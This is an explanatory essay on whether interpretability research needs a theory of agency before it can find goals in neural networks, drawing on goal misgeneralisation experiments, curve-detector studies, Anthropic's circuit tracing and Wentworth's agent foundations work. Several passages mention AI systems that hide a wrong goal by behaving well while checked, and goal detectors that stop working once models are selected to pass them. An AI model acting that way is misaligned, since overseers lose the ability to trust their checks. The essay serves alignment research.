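# Must a theory of agency come before the search for goals inside neural networks?

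## What is the disagreement about?

Interpretability researchers examine the internal workings of a trained neural network to explain what the network computes. Agent foundations is a smaller, more mathematical field whose researchers ask what agents, goals, optimisation and abstraction are. Many people in both fields worry that companies will build powerful AI systems without knowing what those systems aim at, but they disagree about how to find out.

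Empiricists hold that researchers should first observe networks and experiment on them, then form their concepts from what they find. Proponents of the theory-first position hold that interpretability cannot reliably find agency or goals until somebody has a precise account of what those things are. The choice between these positions affects what researchers spend their time on and what anyone should conclude when an interpretability team examines a model and reports that it found no harmful goal.

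### What training leaves behind

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Numbers that represent a piece of text or a picture go in at one end, each unit (or "neuron") combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result, and the numbers at the far end are the network's answer. That answer also depends on a second set of numbers, the weights, which determine how strongly one unit affects the next. Large language models have billions or trillions of weights, and nobody knows how to choose good values for them in advance. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), developers instead start with random values, give the network a snippet of text and have it guess the next word. A separate algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely, and the process repeats trillions of times.

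To train a system that acts, such as one that plays a game, developers often use reinforcement learning. A numerical reward takes the place of the right word, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make choices that brought more reward more likely. The reward is part of the training set-up, and nobody copies it into the network. If the trained network has a goal, that goal is a pattern in the weights that training produced, and it may differ from the one the developers intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced humans who care more about food and love.

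Researchers can read every weight in a neural network, all of which are fixed once training ends, and record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing each input. This is like having a complete wiring diagram of a brain and an electrode on each cell. Yet this information doesn't by itself explain how the network works. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, told Quanta Magazine that the situation reminds him of growing a tomato, because you can water the plant and weed around it and have no idea how it works.

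### Looking inside

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines the terms interpretability researchers use for what they hope to find inside a neural network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "there is a curve here". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations. If a layer has a thousand neurons, its activations are the coordinates of a point **a** in a thousand-dimensional space. If the feature's direction is a vector **d** of length one, the dot product **a**·**d** measures how much of the feature is present. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out a computation, as when curve detectors feed into later neurons that respond to more complicated shapes.

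Many neurons seem to carry more than one feature, which makes them harder to interpret. These polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, in an early image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Another common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. If a probe can correctly tell from the activations alone whether a sentence is in the past tense, even for sentences that weren't in its training data, then the activations contain that information. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the field's methods into observation and intervention along these lines. Interventions can give odd results too. Researchers have found strong evidence that a model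 stores a concept in one place, then altered its knowledge of that concept by changing a different place.

### Cheese or corner?

Suppose developers train a network to steer a cartoon mouse through many thousands of mazes, rewarding it whenever the mouse reaches a piece of cheese. They accidentally put the cheese in the top-right corner of every maze. By the end of training, the mouse reaches the cheese every time, but this doesn't show whether the network's goal is to reach the cheese or the corner.

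If a mouse is trained in mazes where the cheese is always in the same corner, its behavior in training can't show whether it seeks the cheese or the corner. A mouse with either goal can make the same moves and collect the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor one goal over the other. More mazes of the same kind wouldn't help, and even adding a few different ones might not. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves this in a general form. Let α be the share of training mazes in which the cheese is somewhere else, and scale the scores to run from 0 to 1. A corner-seeking mouse loses nothing in the ordinary mazes and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. In practice, training stops when the average score is within some small distance ε of the best. If α is no bigger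 than ε, training can therefore end with a mouse that ignores the cheese.

The obvious test is to move the cheese and watch where the mouse goes. When Langosco and colleagues did this with a real network, the mouse ignored the cheese and ran to the upper right corner. They call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the skill carries over to the new situation without the intended goal.

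Behavioural tests would probably be enough for a mouse, but they can only distinguish between explanations that somebody has thought of. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent mostly kept running to the end. It might have learned to move right, or to head for the tall wall there. They needed further experiments to favour the first explanation, even in a simple arcade game. *High-level interpretability*, a post on detecting an AI's objectives, adds the worry that more capable systems might hide a wrong goal by behaving well while people are checking.

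Researchers might therefore look inside the network that controls the mouse. Suppose a probe finds the cheese's position in the network's activations. This doesn't show that the mouse is seeking the cheese, since a mouse seeking the corner might also represent the cheese's position, perhaps because the cheese was a useful marker for the corner during training. Likewise, finding the corner's position wouldn't show that the mouse is seeking the corner. What else must be true of a representation for it to count as a goal?

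Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) offers the working hypothesis that an agent has a model of the world, a planner that generates actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes, and a representation of values used to choose the preferred outcome. If the mouse has this structure, its goal is whatever is in the values part, but the mouse may not have this structure. Altair notes that the rule "stay against the left wall" gets through any maze that has no loops, and a mouse following it would look purposeful without having a planner or values. So would a mouse that looked up its moves in an enormous table with an entry for every possible sequence of observations.

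*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a network trained on mazes with the cheese in or near the top-right corner. In some test mazes it headed for the corner, and in others for the cheese, so it may be a mistake to ask which of the two is its goal.

### Deconfusion

Agent-foundations researchers spend much of their time on questions that may be bad in this way, and they call this work deconfusion. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the field began, described it in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) as getting to where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. As a ten-year-old, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides gives 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused in much the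 same way. By twenty he no longer was, and he hadn't needed to be cleverer than they were, because he could learn the coherent concepts that later mathematicians had built. Soares thought that "optimization" and "aiming" were still as poorly understood as infinity was in 1700, and he wrote that if pressed to explain either word, he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense.

*Defining agents*, a page on the wiki of the research group Dovetail, describes the hoped-for result, a formal criterion for determining whether a given system contains an agent and, if so, where. Since agents have world models and values, applying the criterion would probably mean locating the values too, which is what anyone looking for goals inside the mouse's network wants. No such criterion exists yet. Altair wrote in 2024 that his group did not even have a conjecture, because a conjecture needs terms precise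 enough to make it true or false.

### Three claims under one slogan

"We need theory first" can mean at least three things, and people often argue for one of them and conclude another.

The claim that theory must come first can be about discovery. On this reading, researchers will not arrive at the right concepts without theory. They have to divide a network into units before they can study it, and if they settle on neurons or directions because those are easy to measure, they may choose the wrong units. Whatever steers the mouse might involve so many neurons at once that a neuron-by-neuron search would never find it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes this argument in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) under the slogan "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". An ontology is the set of basic units into which a description divides its subject. Wentworth doesn't hold the strong form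 of the discovery claim, and he says that finding the natural units requires looking at the system. The strong form looks doubtful, since scientists sometimes discover things for which they had no concept.

The claim can also be about recognition. Researchers may have found the right structure but, without a theory, be unable to tell that it is a goal or that it will keep working as one in untested situations. Suppose someone finds a pattern of activations that tracks the cheese in five hundred mazes, and shows that shifting the pattern shifts the mouse's path. These results leave open whether the pattern is a goal or a landmark, and what the mouse will do in a maze with two cheeses or none. This claim is easier to defend than the one about discovery, because it doesn't depend on how the pattern was found. An empiricist can answer that prediction is enough, and that if the experiments let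 researchers predict what the mouse does in new mazes, it matters little whether the pattern is called a goal. That seems right for new mazes that resemble the old ones, but it's much less clear what would justify such predictions for a system that will face situations unlike any in the laboratory.

Finally, it can be a claim about order in time. According to the Dovetail wiki's page on *Deconfusion*, agent-foundations researchers tend to believe that robust solutions to practical problems need deeper deconfusion before anyone can turn them into specific applications. This doesn't follow from either of the other claims, because a criterion can be indispensable and still be found late. In Soares's own historical example, Michael Faraday discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena, guided by an intuition he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams,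 and James Clerk Maxwell later put that work into a few equations. Soares fairly uses the story to show how much faster a field moves once somebody has made its intuitions precise, but the experiments in it came before the equations.

A defender of the order claim can reply that MIRI's concern sets a deadline for the theory, since it was that people should understand optimisation in theory by the time very powerful systems are at work on real problems. On this reading, the claim allows any amount of experiment before then, but rules out relying on interpretability to show that a powerful system can be trusted while the theory is still missing.

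### Who holds what

The best-known empiricist is Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who has long urged researchers to study networks the way biologists study organisms. His colleague Josh Batson told MIT Technology Review, as quoted by Futurism, that tracing what happens inside a model is "very much a biological type of analysis" and not like maths or physics. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) states the empiricist position more strongly. Cammarata, who works at the start-up Goodfire and helped to study the cat-and-car neuron years ago, now thinks he and others misread such cases. He wants researchers to look at a network's own neurons and circuits and experiment on them, instead of starting from a list of hypothesised features and building tools to extract them. He is arguing against other interpretability researchers, who he thinks assume too much before they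 look. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

Wentworth, MIRI (at least as of 2018) and Dovetail are broadly on the theory-first side.

Many people fit neither description. *High-level interpretability* proposes listing the properties that any objective must have, using the list to rule out parts of the network that lack them, and improving the list in rounds. This approach takes the recognition claim seriously but drops the claim about order. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards specific safety problems on which experiments can measure progress. *Interpretability through two lenses* (2025) asks for more theory, but of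 a different kind, modelled on how thermodynamics describes a gas of countless molecules with a few variables such as pressure and temperature. Such a theory would cover networks in general and might not address agents at all. One reader objected that dangerous behaviour may well occur in unusual cases that such averages would hide.

The theorists also want to study networks. MIRI's 2018 plans included building software to test its researchers' intuitions. Wentworth says he wants to clear up the confusions about agency and abstraction well enough "to do interpretability that works and generalizes robustly". *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) lays out two lines of research, one of which an empiricist could readily take up. It involves training networks on data from the physical world, examining how they represent it, repeating this with other designs and other data, and looking for what recurs.

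## Why study a network the way a biologist studies an organism?

By 2020, Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata, who then worked at OpenAI, had spent thousands of hours with their colleagues looking at single neurons, mostly in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1. They explained why in *Zoom In* (2020), and later empiricists have mostly built on their reasons.

Olah and colleagues thought that pictures of what activates individual neurons might do for neural networks what early microscope drawings did for biology. Microscopes had existed for about fifty years without much effect on science when Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Hooke had no theory of cells and measured little, but his drawings gave biologists a new kind of thing to study.

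Olah and colleagues modeled their three claims about neural networks on three that Theodor Schwann, an early cell theorist, made in 1839. Schwann claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that each cell is both a separate entity and a building block, and that cells form much as crystals do. The claim about crystals was badly wrong, but Olah and colleagues concluded that a bold claim is worth stating clearly even if it may turn out false. They claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that people can study circuits as rigorously as the features in them, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. They called the last claim universality and admitted that their evidence for it was anecdotal.

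The history of the cell is encouraging because observation came before theory, though the theory took discouragingly long to follow. *Micrographia* contained pictures of cells in 1665, more than 170 years before Schwann's cell theory, and a third of that theory was wrong.

A theory-first researcher could agree with much of *Zoom In*. It describes a field with no consensus on what to study, how to study it or how to judge the results, and it quotes the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow as doubting that interpretability has the right definitions. But Olah and colleagues propose making claims small enough to test without first fixing the definitions. It's very hard to say anything both precise and true about how a whole network behaves. Someone who understands a circuit of a dozen features, though, should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, and if the prediction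 fails, they misunderstood the circuit. Each such claim covers a tiny part of the network, but Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break claims about a model's behaviour down into claims about circuits.

### Ten neurons

Their main example was a family of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, each of which seems to detect curves at a particular angle. They chose curves as a middle case, because most researchers already accepted that networks contain edge detectors, while many doubted that they contain detectors for ears or faces. But a neuron that seems to detect curves may instead respond to something that merely tends to accompany them. For example, many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the ten show clocks.

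Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that the neurons detect curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) then reported the experiments in detail.

1. Start with random noise and keep adjusting the pixels so that the neuron fires more. The result is a picture of a curve. The only reason for any change to the noise was that it made the neuron fire more, so this shows cause and not just correlation.
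2. The photographs that make the neuron fire strongly contain curves at the expected angle. Those that make it fire weakly tend to contain flatter or tilted ones.
3. Simple computer-drawn curves excite the neuron by as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, and their colour and brightness make little difference. Straight lines and sharp corners have much less effect.
4. When researchers slowly rotate a photograph, one neuron in the family stops firing as the next one starts.
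5. The weights show how the neuron works. Its main inputs are simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. At each point along the arc, the weights are positive for detectors whose preferred curve runs in the same direction there, and negative for those with the opposite orientation.
6. Later neurons that draw on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, as one would expect.
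7. Researchers can set all the weights by hand, following their account of how the circuit works, and get neurons that behave much like the originals.

The last test is the most demanding, because neurons built from an explanation that left out something important would probably behave differently from the trained ones. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds on drawn curves and found that the handmade neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of sizes and angles.

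Cammarata also labelled more than 800 image patches by eye, without knowing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to each. His labels matched its responses well. When the neuron fired at a patch in which he had seen no curve, a closer look often revealed a faint one. But the neuron fires at about 11 per cent of patches, usually weakly. To see which patches mattered most, the researchers multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the neuron's output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images. That's plausible, but a second function would be hardest to notice in this remainder. They concluded only that anything else the neuron detects must be rare or must excite it weakly. That is good enough for a curve detector, but less reassuring if the worry is a system that behaves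 well except in rare circumstances.

They had expected the work to take a week, but it took months. They said anyone could learn the basics of a neuron family at a glance, but a complete investigation would fill a book. The family they studied also had gaps, angles at which none of the ten neurons responded strongly. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes features that fill such gaps. Researchers found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that can detect features that don't line up with single neurons. An empiricist can fairly count this as a success, since a better instrument corrected the earlier picture. It also shows that the ten neurons were not quite the right units for describing how the network detects curves.

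### A concept nobody had on a list

A sensible person might have guessed that a vision network would contain curve detectors. A better argument for looking first comes from fifteen neurons in the layer before, which Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, found unexpectedly while cataloguing the early layers of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to fine detail (high frequency), such as fur, on one side of a patch and smoothness (low frequency), such as a blurred wall, on the other.

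This makes sense in hindsight, because photographs often show a sharp subject in front of an out-of-focus background, so a sudden change in the amount of detail suggests that an object ends there. The weights fit this explanation. All fifteen neurons draw on the same two groups of earlier neurons, one responding to fine textures and the other to smooth ones, but differ in how they arrange these inputs in space. In the next layer, eight of the twenty neurons most strongly connected to them help detect boundaries.

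No probe would have found these neurons, because a researcher has to name a property before training a probe to detect it, and nobody had named this one. The case therefore counts heavily against the strong discovery claim, that researchers can't find the right concepts without theory.

Some neuroscientists told Olah and colleagues that brains might contain high-low frequency detectors too. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) have since found something close to them, in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons, then trained a network overnight to predict how each neuron would respond to any image. They used the network to generate twenty images for each neuron that were as different as possible but should all excite it strongly. The next day they showed these images to the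 same mice. In tests on 500 neurons, the images produced about 75 per cent of the response to the neuron's best image, compared with the 85 per cent the network had predicted.

Many of the neurons divide their patch of the visual field in two. One part responds to a fixed pattern, and the other to almost any piece of a particular texture. In 77 per cent of a random sample of 1,200 neurons, the texture part was tuned to finer detail. Ding and colleagues say this closely parallels the detectors in artificial networks, but in InceptionV1 both sides respond to a general level of detail, whereas in the mice one side responds to a specific pattern.

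These discoveries did rely on earlier theory in one respect. Vision scientists already had the idea of spatial frequency, and they routinely varied one property of an image at a time and plotted a neuron's response. Schubert and colleagues could test their guess by drawing images that varied the angle of the boundary and the difference in detail across it. It's much less obvious what to vary when testing whether a pattern of activations is a goal.

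### Evolution and gradient descent

Olah often explains this way of working by comparing training with evolution. Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights, and natural selection both follow simple rules but produce results far more complicated than those rules. Interpretability researchers study what gradient descent has produced, much as biologists study what evolution has produced. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a rough note by Olah, calls neural networks a new and alien kind of organism and compares interpretability researchers to the anatomists who performed the first dissections.

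The argument works well against anyone who hopes to deduce a network's contents from how it was trained. You could understand natural selection perfectly and still not know that the liver makes bile until you had opened some animals. But theory-first researchers want a theory of agency, which would describe a kind of thing that training might produce. That makes it closer to a theory of hunger than to a theory of evolution. Anatomists can find a stomach without knowing what hunger is, but they might not be able to find hunger that way.

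The analogy has also been useful in practice. Geneticists simplify complex gene networks by looking for recurring patterns called motifs, and Olah and his collaborators did the same with circuits. When a family of neurons detects the same feature at different angles, as the curve detectors do, researchers can describe the whole family at once, which simplifies some early circuits by as much as a factor of fifty. Olah still warns that the comparisons should be taken with "a big grain of salt".

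*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) gives a different argument, comparing a network to a computer program whose source code is lost. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody can understand a large network by testing it on every one. Programmers have the same problem with an unfamiliar program, and they solve it by reading the instructions. A network's weights are a finite set of instructions, so in principle people could read those too.

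To understand a neural network, researchers have to divide its activations into parts they can understand separately, as a programmer divides memory into variables. These parts are supposed to be features, but Olah concedes that "feature" is surprisingly hard to define. If it means a property people can put into words, the definition excludes features that humans don't understand. If it means any function of the input, then an arbitrary mixture such as "car or cat" is also a feature. He prefers to define features as the independent units that a representation breaks down into, though he admits this is fuzzier. He thinks work can continue before the definition is settled, because struggling with several definitions is sometimes how people come to understand a thing. An agent-foundations researcher might call the same struggle deconfusion, and would want more of it before trusting the results.

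### Rabbits and state capitals

So far, the most ambitious study to describe a language model in biological terms is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). It examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, using a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had developed on a simpler model with eighteen layers.

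Most neurons in a language model are polysemantic, so the researchers trained a stand-in for them with 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any moment. It approximately reproduced what the original neurons computed, and for each prompt the researchers added correction terms for its errors. They did not replace the parts of the model that move information from one word to another, but copied what those parts did on that prompt. Then they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, removed the weak links, and grouped related features by hand. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, they suppressed or boosted the features in the original and checked whether the output changed as expected from the diagram.

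In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The diagram contained a route from Dallas to Texas and from there to Austin, as well as a shortcut that suggested the model had also memorised the connection between the two cities. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones in their place, the model answered "Sacramento".

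Another case bears more directly on goals. The model was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Interfering with these features at the line break changed how the second line was likely to end, but interfering at other points did not. They found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

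Here a representation of an outcome comes before and influences the steps that lead to it, which is part of what people mean by a goal. Finding it didn't require a definition of planning. But this goal lasts for one line of verse, and the model had it because someone asked for a rhyme. Finding an aim that persists across situations would be much harder.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even those examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The diagrams also include correction terms that nobody can interpret. The researchers call their findings existence proofs, meaning that they show a certain mechanism operates in certain cases. That is a reasonable standard for natural history, where one well-documented specimen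 is enough to show that a species exists. But existence proofs can't support the claim that a model has no harmful goal, because that claim is about everything in the model, including whatever it does on the other three-quarters of prompts.

### True or useful?

Lindsey and colleagues think the best test of their method is the discoveries it leads to, just as people judge a microscope by what it lets them see. *Zoom In* had taken the same view. Olah and colleagues had complained that researchers too often asked whether an interpretability method was useful rather than whether it taught them anything true.

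Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind returned to usefulness as the standard in late 2025 with their pragmatic approach. For example, a team that wants to catch a model concealing something can compare a tool that reads activations with one that reads only the model's answers, and drop the activation tool if it catches no more cases than the other. The team doesn't need to care whether it has found the model's fundamental units.

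This is still empiricism, and a team working this way doesn't have to wait for a theory of agency. The approach exposes explanations that are attractive but add nothing. But it needs problems with answers that somebody can check. Nobody can look up the goals of an ordinary trained model, so a team that wanted to measure how well it finds goals would first have to build known ones into a model.

In a 2026 essay, Cammarata instead favors a return to the patient study of a network's own neurons. The empiricists agree that observation comes first, but they now disagree about what to observe and how to tell whether their methods are working.

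### Could some concepts be beyond us?

All of them are betting that people can understand something in the network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the bet explicit by distinguishing the concepts a machine uses from those humans understand, since the machine may use some that humans don't. People could learn some of these with effort, as they learned about high-low frequency detectors. Others might be what the paper calls alien concepts, which affect what the machine does but which no explanation could convey to a human.

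Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the conjecture that this isn't a serious obstacle "explanatory optimism". In its strong form, the conjecture is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. They think interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true. They offer no argument that it is, and they ask other researchers to define its terms properly and try to prove it.

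The available evidence is encouraging but selective. Olah and colleagues found that puzzling neurons usually turned out to have a simple explanation, but their best-studied examples are in layers close to the pixel input, where concepts are likely to be simple. When a diagram of Claude's computation makes no sense, the cause could be an alien concept or just a bad diagram. Even if the weak form is true, it might not help anyone who is looking for goals, because the part people can't understand might determine what the system is trying to do.

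None of the three claims in *Zoom In* mentions goals, and the paper presents the step from circuits to the behaviour of a whole model only as a hope. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that it may be difficult or impossible to turn detailed explanations of low-level parts into higher-level ones. They add that interpretability explains models, but what acts in the world is usually a larger system, in which a model may use tools, call itself repeatedly or work with other models. If an AI agent kept its long-term plans in a file of notes, researchers could map every feature in the model without finding those plans.

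## Why might a theory of agency have to come first?

John Wentworth doubts that researchers can trust their reading of a neural network without a theory of agency and abstraction. He does agree with the empiricists that networks can be understood, and in *The Plan − 2023 Version* he writes that they, like organisms, are more understandable than they look. As a student he argued that nobody should expect to understand evolved systems, since organisms didn't evolve to be understandable, but Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits changed his mind.

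His main argument is in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). Suppose people label a system's actions as good or bad, and training makes the actions labelled good more likely. People will sometimes label a bad action as good, so training will favour actions that look good to them, whether or not they are. Even if every label is right, the system may learn to pursue something that happened to coincide with good labels during training, as the mouse learned to run to the corner. Either way, it ends up pursuing a proxy, something that usually accompanies what people want but isn't the same thing.

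Proxies usually do little harm. Food that looks good, for example, mostly is good. Problems start when somebody optimizes hard for the proxy. This is Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Wentworth retells a story about a Soviet nail factory whose planners rewarded it for the number of nails it made. Within a few years it was making huge numbers of tiny, useless nails. When the planners switched to rewarding total weight, the factory made nails like lumps of steel.

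A proxy has to stay close to what it stands for everywhere optimisation might lead, not only in ordinary cases. Let U(x) be how good an outcome x really is and V(x) the proxy's score for it, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. A system that optimises perfectly for the proxy picks the outcome y with the highest V. If z is the best outcome, then U(y) ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ V(z) − ε ≥ U(z) − 2ε. On a scale of 0 to 100, if the proxy is never off by more than 1, the chosen outcome is at most 2 points worse than the best, however hard the system optimises. The nail count failed because it was a fair measure for ordinary nails but a terrible one for nails that nobody had yet thought of making, and the reward led the factory to make those. Tests on ordinary cases can't establish that a proxy will stay close in such new cases.

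The same problem affects any check on a system's goals. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations in every model they know to have a harmful goal, and treat the pattern as a proxy for the goal. If developers retrain each new model until the pattern disappears, they may get a model that has the same goal but represents it differently. Wentworth thinks researchers need what he calls a True Name, a mathematical definition that still fits its concept under strong optimisation. With True Names for "optimiser" and "goal", they could check directly whether a trained system contained an optimiser with a goal its developers never intended.

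This argument is strongest when somebody optimises against the check. A team that reads the pattern but never trains on it puts it under much less optimisation pressure. But it would be hard to keep a useful check out of the selection process. A company that discards models that fail the check and releases one that passes has selected for passing, even if it never trained on the check. The check may also stop working on a new kind of model.

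### A leak with no correlation

Wentworth uses an example from secrecy to counter the common belief that every definition is an imperfect proxy and that looking for True Names is therefore hopeless. Engineers build a device that gives off stray radio signals, and they ensure that these signals have zero correlation with the device's internal signals. An adversary still recovers some of the secret by using more complicated statistics. If the engineers had ensured zero mutual information between the two sets of signals, no adversary could have learned anything from the radio signals.

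A leaked value can reveal information about a secret even when the two are uncorrelated. Suppose the secret X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a device leaks Y = X². The average of X is 0, and so is the average of XY, because XY = X³, which equals X for these three values. The covariance, which is the average of XY minus the product of the averages of X and Y, is therefore 0, and so is the correlation. But an adversary who sees Y can tell whether X is 0, and so can guess the secret correctly two thirds of the time, compared with one third without Y.

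Mutual information measures this leak in bits. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a quantity is H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over its possible values, and the mutual information is the amount by which seeing Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Before the leak, H(X) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Afterwards, no uncertainty remains in the third of cases where Y = 0, and one bit remains in the two thirds where Y = 1, because X could be 1 or −1. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.67 bits, so Y reveals about 0.92 of the original 1.58 bits.

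If the mutual information is zero, the probabilities for X are the same whatever Y turns out to be, so no calculation on Y can improve an adversary's guess. The definition doesn't depend on any particular method of attack, so it covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

The example shows that some definitions survive optimisation, but the guarantee covers only the signal that the engineers thought to name. A guarantee about the radio doesn't rule out leaks through the device's power consumption. The engineers also have to establish that the mutual information is zero in a physical device, where a limited number of measurements could miss a faint dependence. Even with an equally good definition of "goal", researchers would still have to decide which quantities in a network to apply it to.

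Wentworth concedes that people sometimes solve such problems without a True Name. Competitive markets and reputations got people decent nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of either. The one-time pad, a cipher that uses a random key as long as the message, seemed obviously secure before anyone could prove it was. But people also got markets and encryption wrong repeatedly, often with disastrous results, because it's hard to tell which parts of a lucky design make it succeed. He once estimated a roughly 10 per cent chance that ordinary training, with developers fixing problems as they notice them, would be enough to align AI.

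### Rocks, widgets and neurons

His second argument, "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", concerns which quantities to look at. In Wentworth's example, a company divides a project between a team piling up rocks and a team testing widgets. The manager decides that the teams need to consult each other only about office space. A widget tester then proposes a giant resonator that will shake the whole building, and the manager approves it because it doesn't affect the office-space budget. The manager's convenient division of the work left out one way the teams could interfere with each other. Better divisions exist, but people have to study the work to find them.

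Wentworth thinks that interpretability researchers make the manager's mistake, and that polysemantic neurons are the result. For example, a network might represent "cat" by the direction (1, 1) and "car" by the direction (1, −1) in a layer of two neurons. The first neuron becomes more active for both cats and cars, so it looks polysemantic to a researcher who reads one neuron at a time, even though the network represents the two concepts separately.

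Most interpretability researchers would agree and say that this is why they look for directions. Wentworth replies that directions are a convenient choice too. He says the same of certain simple components of a network's weights. Researchers have edited these components to change what a language model states as fact, but the results aren't very robust. He compares this to someone who insists on describing a complicated system as a decision tree, finds that the tree has to be enormous, and concludes that the system is hopelessly complex.

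That may well be what has happened with neural networks, but the argument shows only that bad units can make a simple system look messy, not that good units exist. If researchers always blame mess on their choice of units, no amount of it could convince them that a network has no neat description. Wentworth's reasons for optimism come from elsewhere, such as biology, where systems that looked hopeless have often turned out to be understandable.

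Wentworth also wants researchers to look at the system, but he expects less from looking than an empiricist does. He thinks experiments can sometimes reveal that researchers have chosen the wrong units, but seldom tell them which to choose instead. The curve detectors are a partial counterexample, since a sparse autoencoder found features that filled gaps in the family of ten neurons. Wentworth could fairly answer that nobody knows whether those features are the right units either.

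Theorists can make the same mistake, and Wentworth warns that inexperienced ones mostly do so by inventing ad hoc definitions. One of his own tests shows how this can happen. He took equations that biologists had developed from experiments to describe how *E. coli* bacteria steer by chemical signals, and looked for a simple probabilistic model of the world embedded in them. The calculation was extremely unstable because his definition left far too much open. He concluded that it omitted constraints people rely on when they see something as an agent, perhaps including a requirement that the parts of an agent's world model correspond to things in its environment. The failure supports his view that the obvious definitions aren't good enough, but he found the problem by testing his definition on equations describing a real organism.

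### Wentworth's plan

Once he has a theory of agency and abstraction, Wentworth wants to use it to read an AI's internal concepts, find one that would make a good target, and replace the system's existing target with it. He calls the last step retargeting the search. This step assumes that the AI has a general-purpose search process whose target people can replace, which he treats as an open question.

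Wentworth works from two directions to find the right units. In the first, he starts with the physical world and asks which summaries of it any observer would find useful. In a box of gas, for example, collisions quickly wipe out almost everything an observer knew about individual molecules, but quantities such as the total energy remain useful. He tries to generalize this idea with his mathematics of "natural latents". In the second, he starts with trained systems and asks how patterns in the data end up in the weights. He hopes to connect the two with a "grand theorem" that certain structures in trained systems correspond to natural abstractions in the world. Interpretability researchers would then know which structures to examine and what they represent.

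Progress has been slower than he hoped. In the original version of *The Plan* (2021), he expected his field to go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap within about five years. In his latest update, at the end of 2025, he called natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far. He said the search for the next one was "very exploratory" and that he understood the side concerned with trained systems less well than the other. One commenter thought he was jumping from a few examples to a general theory, repeating a mistake for which Francis Bacon criticised the followers of Aristotle. The commenter wanted him to study many particular concepts in detail first, and to generalise slowly.

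### Aiming at the Moon

The best-known defence of theory-first research is a piece of fiction, *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The story is set in a world where people have built aircraft without discovering Newton's laws or calculus. Beth belongs to a group that wants to reach the Moon. Alfonso suggests aiming a spaceplane at it and having the pilot adjust on the way. Beth answers that the right path may not involve pointing the nose at the Moon, and that nobody yet understands rocket trajectories well enough to know what the path is.

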